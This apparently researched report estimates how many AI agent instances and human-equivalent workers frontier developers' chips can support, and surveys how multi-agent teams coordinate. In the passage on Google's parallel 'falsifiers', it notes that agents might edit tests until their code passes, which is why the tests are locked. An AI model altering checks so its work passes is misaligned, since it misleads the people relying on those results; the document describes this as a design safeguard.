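The estimate for OpenAI is among the better supported, because the company has disclosed that its computing used 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling, as described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). As a check, it also worked from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

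The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain because Google and Meta also use chips for other purposes, such as choosing which ads to show. Anthropic's figure is based largely on an estimate of its power capacity that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors.

In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving its products. Half of its total is about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or about 11 percent of the roughly 8 million in Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6. That share of the streams would be about 60 million with 8,000 tokens of input, or 1.5 million with 128,000.

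For a model that costs four times as much to run, those numbers fall to about 15 million and 400,000. They would be lower still on the older chips in OpenAI's fleet, while cache reuse would raise the number of agents with long contexts. The research half of the fleet also runs many instances, such as when models practise tasks in reinforcement learning. In late 2025, OpenAI could probably have run between several hundred thousand and a few tens of millions of instances of a leading model, depending mostly on how long their contexts were.

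These totals may leave out some chips that run a developer's models. For example, Epoch AI's total for OpenAI excludes the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, because OpenAI doesn't pay for them and probably couldn't move them to research. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25 percent.

The AI 2027 forecast put the world's total at 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million and that 12 to 16 million were running. The forecast put the leading company's average for 2025 at 1 million. OpenAI's compute grew from about 390,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents over the year, so its average was close to that.

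For 2026, the forecast assumed the leading company would average 4 million. If OpenAI quadruples its computing power again, as Epoch AI thought likely in May, it will average about 3.8 million. But OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing that year, more than the $30 billion the forecast assumed for the leading company.

The forecast was also too low for the world. Its figure for the end of 2026 was 40 million H100-equivalents, while the threefold growth that Epoch AI expects would give about 60 million. It also assumed that a company would use only 30 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers in 2025, whereas OpenAI used about half. These comparisons don't test the forecast's numbers for 2027, which depend on chips and a superintelligent model that did not exist when the forecast was made.

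### Competition for chips

OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and the five developers in the table together probably used less than half. The rest ran smaller developers' language models, image and video generators, scientific models and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. A leading developer could therefore run several times as many instances if it outbid these users.

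OpenAI and Anthropic have gradually been taking a larger share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with 20 percent of the total between them, and both growth rates continue. The companies would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry could make chips and build data centres.

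In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI (now SpaceXAI). Anthropic may pay up to $15 billion a year for this and part of a second data centre, Colossus 2. This is a small example of the bidding for chips that Steven Byrnes expected AGI to cause. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026. In all of 2025, Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on cloud computing.

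Competition for chips has made them more expensive. By May 2026, renting a GPU for an hour cost about 30 percent more than at the start of the year. Anthropic had also lowered its customers' usage limits at busy times and given them incentives to use its models at other hours.

### How fast supply and demand are growing

The world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. In May 2026, Epoch AI projected that the number of tokens the world can produce with a model the size of Kimi K2.6 would grow at a similar rate, 3.4-fold a year. Memory speed was growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, but the slower-growing resource eventually limits output.

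Later measurements suggest that the capacity to run agents is growing faster. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that this capacity grew by a factor of 4.6, while 8-bit computing power grew by a factor of only 2.6. Newer chips serve agents much better than their arithmetic speed implies, as the comparison between the GB300 and the H200 also showed. Projections based only on H100-equivalents therefore probably understate how quickly the possible number of agents is growing.

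Demand appears to be growing faster still. Google's token count and an estimate for all providers have both grown about tenfold in a year. In May 2026, Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second and the whole world about 5 billion. Both figures include tokens that models read as well as those they wrote. If the models read eight tokens for every one they wrote, Google's output was about 130 million tokens a second. The Blackwell chips could have produced many times that number with short contexts.

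With long contexts, the chips have much less spare capacity. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI estimates is about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If all the software engineers who use AI daily used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input per request, the chips could produce only 500 million a second.

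These comparisons are rough because the token counts mix small and large models, and nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. But if demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4- to 4.6-fold, demand will double or triple relative to supply each year. Epoch AI expects prices for the largest models would then rise and many everyday users would move to smaller ones, which are improving quickly. That shift would increase the total number of instances.

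In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), Epoch AI researchers Jason Li and Lynette Bye estimate the supply of agents over the next few years in another way. They start from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, because it limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They use projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips the industry could produce, then multiply this by the number of agents each chip can run.

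One estimate is that existing chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best models of October 2026. Running nonstop, those agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, before adjusting for how much an agent gets done in an hour. That range corresponds to about 33 million to 167 million agents, since each would work 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a normal 40-hour week.

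With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. Stewart (2026), summarizing the research in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion as the upper bound. GB300s sustained 57.5 agents per chip with that model, so 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips, roughly ten times the number of Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's earlier model. On 33 million chips, the range for the best models would mean only one to five agents per chip. Using a cheaper model instead of a leading one can therefore increase the number of agents by a factor of 10 to 60.

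Both estimates assume that all the chips run agents, but developers also need chips for training and research, and builders may not finish the data centres on time. To calculate how much money the agents could earn, Li and Bye assume that only 20 percent of the computing power serves paying customers. On that assumption, about 7 million to 33 million agents using the best models would serve customers.

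There might not be enough demand for even that many agents. Li and Bye calculate that the agents would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at October 2026 prices. The leading developers' revenue has been growing about fivefold a year, faster than that of any company their size in history. If this continues, their revenue will reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster than that, companies will have to cut prices, use more of the chips for research or leave some of them idle.

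## How many human workers would those instances equal?

At 35 tokens a second, one stream produces about 3 million tokens in 24 hours. How many workers that equals depends on how many tokens it takes to do a person's daily work. Reasonable estimates range from 240,000 to 8 million, so the same stream could equal nearly 13 workers or less than half of one.

A model may write thousands of tokens to work out something a person sees at a glance, but it may translate a page using far fewer tokens than a human translator would think through.

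The number of human workers also depends on the kind of work. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from early 2026, estimates that an agent can be 10 to 100 times as productive as a person at writing code and reports, but no faster at operating ordinary desktop software. In one test of operating such software, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 72.7 percent of the tasks, about the same as people, but other research found that agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

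The post estimates 6.8 million "digital employees" worldwide by counting each stream of 100 tokens a second as one employee. It assumes that each employee works 40 hours a week but has chips reserved around the clock. If they worked in shifts, the same chips could support about four times as many.

A better unit is the human-equivalent worker, the amount of inference that does as much of a given kind of work as one person does in a working day. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run between 100,000 and 80 million of these, depending on the conversion method.

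### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

Epoch AI first estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, by combining a calculation based on computing capacity with one based on usage. OpenAI was using roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, which could perform about 10^25 useful FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The usage calculation started from the roughly 4 billion messages ChatGPT was sending each day. At 4,000 tokens each, these came to 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for customers who reach the models through their own software makes 20 trillion.

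The simplest way to convert tokens into workers is to compare them with the number of words a person thinks. People think many more words than they speak or write, so Epoch AI used an estimated thinking speed of 380 words a minute. Over eight hours, this comes to about 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

Thinking speed is hard to measure, and forecasters use different values. AI 2027 assumes 10 words a second, or 600 a minute, which would reduce the result to about 50 million. A bigger problem is that this method treats a token from GPT-5 as equal in value to a token of human thought.

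Epoch AI's second method avoids this by counting the tokens the model uses to complete a task. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, timed people doing a set of software tasks and had models attempt the same ones. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

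This is the more convincing method because it compares finished work. But the result applies to software tasks, and the count must leave out tokens that a model only reads. *Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, quotes figures from RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, in which agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote only 499,000 in an average eight-hour run. Dividing a total that includes tokens read by the tokens written per task would greatly overstate the workforce.

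A much older method divides the available computing power by an estimate of the brain's. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it performs about 8.6 × 10^19 a day. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would equal a little over 100,000 brains.

| What Epoch AI compared | One worker's day | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Tokens used on hour-long software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 million to 24 million |
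| Computing power and the brain's | 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP | About 100,000 |

The brain figure counts all 24 hours of the day, while the other two count eight hours of work. On an eight-hour day, the brain figure would be about 350,000. It also depends on how fast the brain computes, which nobody knows well. Steven Byrnes's guess of 10^14 FLOP per second would give ten times as many workers.

The brain method gives so few workers mainly because it assigns so much computation to each human thought. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second and thinks at 380 words a minute would use about 120 trillion FLOP per token, 200 to 1,200 times as much as GPT-5. The comparison can be useful for imagining a future AI whose design is unknown, as *Counting AGIs* does. For a model that already exists, it makes more sense to measure how much computation it uses to do a job.

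Epoch AI combined the thinking-speed and task-based methods because it did not know how many human tokens one GPT-5 token was worth. The combined median was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. The brain-based result of 100,000 workers is about 70 times smaller than that median, although Epoch AI describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate.

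Prices give a rough check. By caseymilkweed's calculation, also from METR's data, about $80 of model use did 13 hours of human work. That is about $6 per hour of work, roughly the price of renting an H100 for half an hour. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents, running day and night, would equal about 3 million people working eight hours a day, which is near the bottom of the task-based range. The true number could be higher, because the price of using a model includes profit as well as the cost of the chips.

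The same blogger calculated that all the Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2024 could do 8 million hours of expert work every hour, equal to about 1 percent of the world's 1 billion knowledge workers. That comparison assumes people work around the clock. If the chips run 168 hours a week and each person works 40, the share rises to about 3 percent.

### Tasks the models cannot do

Epoch AI's figure of 7 million covers only work that the models of the time could already do. Most jobs include some tasks that a model fails at no matter how many tokens it uses.

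Epoch AI has since tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round with newer models, in which none of the six tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A person still has to find and fix what is wrong with work that earns two thirds of the marks, so three such models are not equivalent to two employees.

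Some people object to human equivalents altogether. One commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that the unit works only if AI has roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as people. An AI might be 10 percent better than experts at forming new concepts and 1,000 percent better at work it can do quickly or in parallel, and a single number of workers would hide that difference. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the number is still useful as a minimum once an AI is at least as good as top experts at everything, because each AI could replace an expert in any role. He agreed that the unit doesn't necessarily make sense for earlier systems, which include all those in Epoch AI's estimate.

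### What has changed since October 2025

OpenAI now has many more chips. If its computing power quadruples in 2026 and half still goes to inference, Epoch AI's later figures imply that it will have about 3.5 million H100-equivalents for inference by the end of the year. That is seven times as many as in the October 2025 estimate and, with nothing else changed, would raise the median from 7 million workers to about 50 million.

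Models can also work for longer without help. By early 2026, the best coding agents could work on their own for hours at a time, up from a few minutes, according to *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities in work relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Longer tasks widen the range of work that the estimate covers, but they don't increase the number of workers. They may reduce it, because they build up long contexts and the chips can serve fewer of those at once.

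The best models also produce many more tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 produced 275 million on a standard set of nine tests, almost four times the median for competing systems (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). The average task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54. If a model uses four times as many tokens to do the same work, a given number of tokens equals a quarter as many workers.

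Tokens from the best available model have become more expensive, although tokens from a model as good as GPT-5 have become much cheaper. Epoch AI used a price of $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 in 2025. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives a price of $40 for Fable 5.2, 20 percent less than the previous version.

Suppose OpenAI used all its inference chips at the end of 2026 for a model that needs four times as many tokens per task as GPT-5 and four times as much computation per token. Even with seven times as many chips, OpenAI could run the equivalent of only about 3 million workers, less than half as many as before, though the model could do much harder work than GPT-5. This is a rough illustration, because a higher price may reflect more profit instead of more computation, and Fable 5.2's long answers may not be typical of OpenAI's models.

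More recently, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put OpenAI's AI workforce at 10 million in 2026 and said he expects it to reach a billion within three years, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic拥有的AI劳动力，将超过全人类*. His 2026 figure is close to Epoch AI's old median. His forecast assumes that the effective number of workers at the leading companies keeps growing about tenfold a year.

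Li and Bye estimate that agents running on all companies' chips could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, more than their estimate of about 100 million American knowledge workers. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the agents could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. These figures compare only working hours, so an agent that takes six hours to do an hour's work counts as much as one that takes ten minutes. The estimate therefore doesn't replace the task-based conversion.

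### Fewer workers at first

Developers can improve a model's results by training it more or by letting it reason for longer on each task. One training run serves every copy, but longer reasoning increases the compute each copy uses. If the first AI able to do a difficult job relies mostly on longer reasoning, its developer will be able to run far fewer copies than forecasts based on training clusters imply.

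In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Toby Ord (2025) considers a developer that reaches a new level of performance by using 100 times as much inference on each task. The same chips can then do only 1 percent as many tasks as they could with an equally capable model that did not need the extra reasoning. The developer could run 1 percent as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed. With this much extra reasoning, even the fast copies that Amodei expected might be slower than people.

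The extra computation also raises the cost. If an AI can do a job for much less than a person's wage, its developer can profit immediately and spend the money on chips for more copies. Ord argues that an AI that depends on long reasoning might at first cost more than a human worker. The developer could still show it to policymakers or use it for safety research, which would give governments some time to prepare before the AI had a large effect on the economy.

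Greenblatt quantifies the same argument in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. He supposes that a developer can spend $15 million an hour on computing, and that the first AIs to match top human experts cost ten times as much as the experts. An expert costs $300 an hour, so each AI costs $3,000 an hour and the developer can run 5,000 at once. The AIs also work about four times as many hours a week, so they equal 20,000 human experts. The forecasts by Karnofsky, Davidson and Finnveden had suggested tens or hundreds of millions.

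The $15 million comes from OpenAI's spending of about $5 billion on computing in 2024, tripled each year for three years. That projection has been close so far, since it implies $45 billion for 2026 and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion. The tenfold cost is only an assumption.

A company might not choose to run these AIs even if it could. Greenblatt points out that it may get more done by completing more tasks with less computation on each. Customers already make this choice. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., SemiAnalysis, 2026) says that many tasks can't justify the price of Fable 5.2.

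Long reasoning can probably reduce the number of workers only so far. Ord cites evidence that ten times as much inference improves results about as much as 3 to 10 times as much training, but that the gains often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten. Reasoning also helps some tasks much more than others. A company can spend 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematical problem without spending more on other tasks, so there would be few workers for the hardest problems and many for everything else.

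Developers can also use long reasoning during training. A model solves problems slowly, and the developer trains a new model on the solutions so that it can reach them with less reasoning. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI used its reasoning model o1 in this way to help train o3. If this works well, developers can use the expensive AI to produce a cheap one, and the shortage of workers may not last long.

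### How quickly the cost falls

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

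The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, which is when Ord and Greenblatt expect AI workers to be scarce. It falls by about 66 percent a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and by 32 percent a quarter after two years. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which uses a different set of tests, found in August 2026 that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier.

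At the initial rate of decline, an AI that cost ten times as much as a human expert would cost about the same as the expert after a little over six months. At the average rate of 47 percent a quarter, it would take about 11 months. Greenblatt thought the shortage might last three months or less, because the AIs would speed up research into making AI cheaper.

A reader asked Greenblatt whether such a short delay would matter. He answered that it would, because once AIs as good as top experts are cheap, the money that used to buy one of them can buy a system substantially better than any human. A developer with millions of expert-level AI workers would therefore also have a smaller number of superhuman ones.

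These price trends may overstate how fast the number of workers will grow. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. When that extra profit disappears, the price falls, but each chip can still run only as many workers as before. One reader made a similar point about investors, whose money lets AI companies sell at a loss. Another argued that the cost of real work includes failed attempts, checking and a person's approval, and that this total probably falls much more slowly than the cost of answering test questions.

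Even so, the number of GPT-5-level workers OpenAI could run has probably grown enormously. Seven times the chips and a 13-fold fall in cost would turn the median of 7 million into more than 600 million. Part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips and lower profits, so a few hundred million is more plausible. With a model as demanding as Fable 5.2, the same chips might run only about 3 million workers. Either number would be misleading for a single large project, where output also depends on how well the workers coordinate.

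## How are many instances organised, and how do they share what they know?

Instances share weights but not contexts, so when one learns something, it has to write it down and the others have to read it. Writing and reading both use tokens, and whatever an instance reads takes up room in its context.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for software developers, puts a team's token use at 3 to 10 times that of a single agent on an equivalent task, because several agents have to read the same background, send each other messages and summarise their results for one another. If teams did every job, chips that can run a million separate agents would therefore get through only as much work as 100,000 to 330,000 agents working alone. Anthropic has seen developers spend months building an elaborate team, then find that one agent with better instructions did as well.

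A team can still be worth using when a job would overload one instance's context, has parts that can run in parallel, or needs different tools for different parts. Developers organise teams in five main ways, and many products combine several of them.

### Independent attempts

The simplest way to use many agents is to give them all the same task, keep them apart, and choose among the results. Each agent sees only the task and its own work, and the person or program choosing sees only the finished answers. Grok 4 Heavy, a 2025 system from xAI, was an early product that ran several agents in parallel on the same task, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025).

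One way to choose among the agents' answers is a vote, which works if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Another is to test every answer, which works if at least one is right. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of succeeding, 20 independent attempts will include at least one success 88 percent of the time. A vote among the same 20 could easily pick a wrong answer that several agents gave.

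Google's programming tool Antigravity has a command called /teamwork, in which agents try solutions in parallel. Automatic checks that Google calls "falsifiers" determine which solutions work, as KIberblick's *Antigravity* (2026) describes. A falsifier can be a set of software tests, a simulator, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or a measurement of how fast the code runs. When agents rewrite a large program, the falsifier is the program's original test suite. The agents cannot change these tests, because they might otherwise edit one until their code passed it.

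If one agent fails, the team loses only that attempt. The bottleneck is choosing among the results, particularly when no program can test them. If 100 agents each write a 2,000-token essay, a judge has 200,000 tokens to read. The agents also can't warn each other about problems. If one discovers in the first minute that a data file is corrupt, the other 99 each have to discover it themselves.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices, so 20 attempts may produce fewer than 20 different approaches. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them each created a separate line of development for their code and gave it the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

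### An orchestrator with subagents

Anthropic recommends that most developers start with one orchestrator and some subagents, because this handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination. In its 2025 research system, an early example, a lead agent divided a question into separate parts and started a subagent to search for material on each one. The subagents worked at the same time and sent their main findings to the lead agent, which wrote the answer. Anthropic found that this kind of search was substantially more accurate than a single agent's, because the subagents could cover more sources. However, teams often take longer than one agent would, because they do so much more computation in total.

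A subagent sees its instructions and whatever it finds, while the orchestrator sees the subagents' reports. Subagents can't see each other's work, so the orchestrator has to pass on anything one needs from another. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a team reviewing a change to a program. One subagent checks security and finds a flaw in how users log in. The flaw affects the conclusions of another subagent, which is judging the program's overall design, but that subagent will learn of it only if the orchestrator notices the connection.

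If a subagent fails, the orchestrator can give its part of the task to a new one. If the orchestrator fails, everything stops. Google (2026) dealt with both problems when it had a team of agents in Antigravity build a simple operating system from a single prompt. The team used 93 subagents and would have cost $917 at Google's public prices. The system could run the game Doom, though it lacked many features of a modern operating system.

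The orchestrator in this team wrote no code. It divided the work into milestones, and its subagents specialised in jobs such as planning, programming, reviewing or looking for weaknesses. Another agent, the Sentinel, started the orchestrator and supervised the project. Subagents regularly updated progress files, and a timer checked the date on each file. If a file went too long without a change, the Sentinel shut down the stuck agent and started a replacement.

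The orchestrator's context would also have filled up long before the project was finished, so Google limited how many subagents one orchestrator could start. When an orchestrator reached the limit, it wrote all its information about the state of the project into files and started a successor, which read the files and took over.

In a variant of this design, the workers take one task after another from a shared queue and keep their contexts, so a worker that has spent hours on one part of a program can use what it has learned about it. This suits jobs such as moving dozens of separate services to new software. But the workers run for long periods without reporting, and two of them can make incompatible changes that neither detects. The coordinator must also handle one worker finishing in two minutes and another in twenty.

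### A tree of orchestrators

A single orchestrator can't read everything a very large team produces. If 1,000 agents each write a report of 1,000 tokens, the orchestrator has a million tokens in its context before it starts its answer. Even for Kimi K2.6, which has an unusually small cache, that context would take about 33 gigabytes of memory. A model's answers can also get worse as its context grows.

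The usual remedy, in companies and in software, is to add layers of management. Suppose each orchestrator reads ten reports of 1,000 tokens and writes a summary of the same length. A hundred orchestrators read the original reports, ten more read those hundred summaries, and one at the top reads the last ten. The 111 orchestrators read 10,000 tokens each, or 1.11 million in total, which is only slightly more than the single orchestrator read. Comparing tokens with one another takes only about a ninetieth as much arithmetic, because that arithmetic grows with the square of the context length.

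The tree adds little delay. At 35 tokens a second, a 1,000-token summary takes about half a minute to write, so three layers take about a minute and a half, plus reading time.

The main drawback is lost information, because every finding goes through three summaries, each a tenth as long as the text it covers. An original report of 1,000 tokens gets an average of 100 tokens in the first summary, ten in the second and one in the third. If each summary keeps 80 percent of the important findings, only about half of them reach the final answer. When the orchestrator at the top decides what the team should do next, it has only about ten tokens, or seven or eight words, describing each agent's work.

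Of any agent's 999 colleagues, 900 are in a different main branch of the tree. To reach one of them, a finding must go up through three orchestrators and down through two more, any of which may shorten it or decide that it doesn't matter.

A failure does more damage the higher in the tree it happens. Losing one of the lowest orchestrators cuts off ten agents, losing one in the middle layer cuts off a hundred, and losing the top one stops the project. Successors and progress files like Google's can limit the damage, but a successor has only the information its predecessor wrote down.

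### Agents that message one another

Agents can message each other directly instead of going through an orchestrator. Each agent then sees what others choose to send it, but a large team has many possible senders. A thousand agents form 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs, and doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If every agent sent a 100-token update to every other, each would receive about 100,000 tokens, and the whole team would read about 100 million tokens in one round of updates.

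Large teams can therefore use direct messages only if most pairs of agents never communicate. The 10,000 or so agents on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project formed about 50 million pairs, but each agent sent only about 500 messages, or one every ten or eleven minutes.

Messages also have to reach the right agents. One solution is a message bus, in which agents label their messages by topic and a program called a router delivers them to every agent that has signed up for that topic. In Anthropic's example of a company's computer security system, one agent sorts incoming alerts, and the router sends those about suspicious network traffic to one specialist agent and those about possible password theft to another. The company can add a third specialist without changing the first two, since agents don't address messages to each other directly.

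If the router breaks down, all the work stops. A more awkward failure is when the router keeps running but drops a message or sends it to the wrong agent, so that nothing crashes but the alert is never investigated. The cause can be hard to find because one alert may set off a chain of messages among five agents, and no single agent sees all of them. When an ordinary agent fails, the others lose whatever it had learned but not yet sent.

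### A shared workspace

Agents can also leave their findings in a shared workspace, such as a database, a folder of files, a code repository or a forum. The map of statements that helped agents prove Fermat's Last Theorem is one example. Any agent can read anything in the workspace, but it knows only the parts it has read.

In Google's Antigravity, the /swarm command starts a group of named agents that divide up a task and work on it in parallel (Google, *Swarm (/swarm)*). They coordinate on a shared message board, and a verifier checks their work. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* that the command was still a preview in November.

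A searchable workspace greatly reduces how much the agents have to read. The table compares four ways of using 1,000 reports of 1,000 tokens each. The last row assumes each agent searches for reports relevant to its task and reads five.

| Who reads the reports | Most that one agent reads | Total for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent reads all the others' reports | 999,000 tokens | 999 million tokens |
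| One orchestrator reads them all | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| A tree, with ten reports per reader | 10,000 tokens | 1.11 million tokens |
| Every agent searches and reads five | 5,000 tokens | 5 million tokens |

With search, the total grows only in proportion to the number of agents, and every agent can read the original reports instead of a summary of a summary. But an agent finds only what it thinks to look for. If two reports contradict each other, an orchestrator that has read both may notice, while agents that have each read only one will not. Someone also has to combine the findings into one answer, so a large team probably needs an orchestrator or a tree as well as a workspace.

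Anthropic tested a shared forum by having 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents all received the same prompt, could post on the forum, and reviewed each other's findings. Another agent decided which flaws were real and new. Forum agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately, each assigned to a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

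About half of the 266 flaws found by the forum agents were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search, so the totals are not a fair comparison. Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient when counting only the core code. But the forum did change how the agents worked. They built tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and the separate agents found only 12 of the same flaws.

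When an agent in a shared workspace fails, the others can continue, and its notes are still there. The other agents need a way to tell that it has abandoned its task, such as the dates on Google's progress files. The workspace itself must also keep running, but ordinary databases already have backups for that purpose.

With nobody in charge, agents may do the same work twice or change the same file at once. Software engineers have long had solutions for these problems, such as letting a worker reserve a file while editing it. A less familiar problem is that agents can keep replying to each other's notes indefinitely without getting closer to an answer. Anthropic advises developers to decide in advance what will end the work, such as a time limit, several rounds without new findings, or one agent's judgment that the answer is good enough.

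Agents can also overload the resources they share. In one experiment, Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

How well agents share a workspace depends heavily on the model. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents a forum, a code repository and 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Agents running the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned most of those changes. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided these conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Sonnet 5 agents were the only ones that regularly worked on each other's files and still got most of their changes into the game.

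The prompt mattered much less. Giving a team a list of roles or making one agent chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, so the experiment measures only how well the agents combined their code. Still, the result fits Epoch AI's 2025 prediction that elaborate prompts would give way to models trained to work together.

### What gets lost in a hand-off

A subagent that reads 60,000 tokens and sends back one page leaves out nearly everything it read. Much of the omitted material is useless to anyone else, but reports also tend to leave out why the agent made a choice and what it tried that failed. The next agent may need both.

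Anthropic observed a software team whose agents specialised as planner, programmer, tester and reviewer. The agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. In such a team, the tester lacks the programmer's reasons for choosing a design, and the reviewer hasn't seen the alternatives that failed. Anthropic compares this loss of context to the game of telephone, in which a message gets more distorted each time someone repeats it.

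It recommends dividing a job according to what each agent needs to know. The agent that writes a feature should also write the tests for it, because its context already contains the relevant information. One agent can research Asian markets while another researches European markets, since neither needs the other's sources. Two agents can also write two parts of a program separately if they have agreed exactly how the parts will exchange data.

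An agent working alone has a similar problem when its context fills up. Google's operating system took 15,314 calls to the model and about 2.6 billion tokens, including text that the agents reread from the cache, or an average of about 170,000 tokens per call. To let an agent continue, software can replace the older part of its context with a summary, a process developers call compaction. The agent can then no longer see any detail that the summary omitted. Compaction has improved enough that a single agent can now handle many jobs that once needed a team.

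Keeping the original text in a file lets an agent go back to it when the summary isn't enough, but this works only if the summary gives the agent some reason to look.

Even agents that can talk freely may fail to share important information. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and then vote on a choice between two options, in tasks such as hiring or buying property. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had some facts of its own, and these should have been enough to show the group which option was right. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups running the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right.

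Some agents never mentioned the facts that only they knew, or dropped them once the others seemed to agree, as groups of people also do. There were only four agents, so the volume of messages can't explain these results. A good message system or a searchable workspace won't be enough for a thousand agents if they don't recognise which of their findings the others need.

Developers can copy an agent with its whole context, so that every copy starts a job knowing everything the original knew, without needing a summary. But nobody can merge the copies in the same way after they have worked separately. The copies can combine what they have learned only by writing it down for each other to read.

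Explaining a task to an agent also takes about as much compute as doing a task of similar length, since both consist of reading and writing tokens. For people, an hour's meeting adds little to a month's work, but an agent that needs 5,000 tokens to explain a job it could finish in 3,000 should do the job itself.

### When a separate context helps

An agent often works better without information it doesn't need. Anthropic describes a customer service agent trying to find out why a product has stopped working. To check the order, the agent would have to load more than 2,000 tokens of purchases and delivery details. If a subagent looks up the order instead, the main agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter and doesn't have to reread about 1,900 irrelevant ones at every later step.

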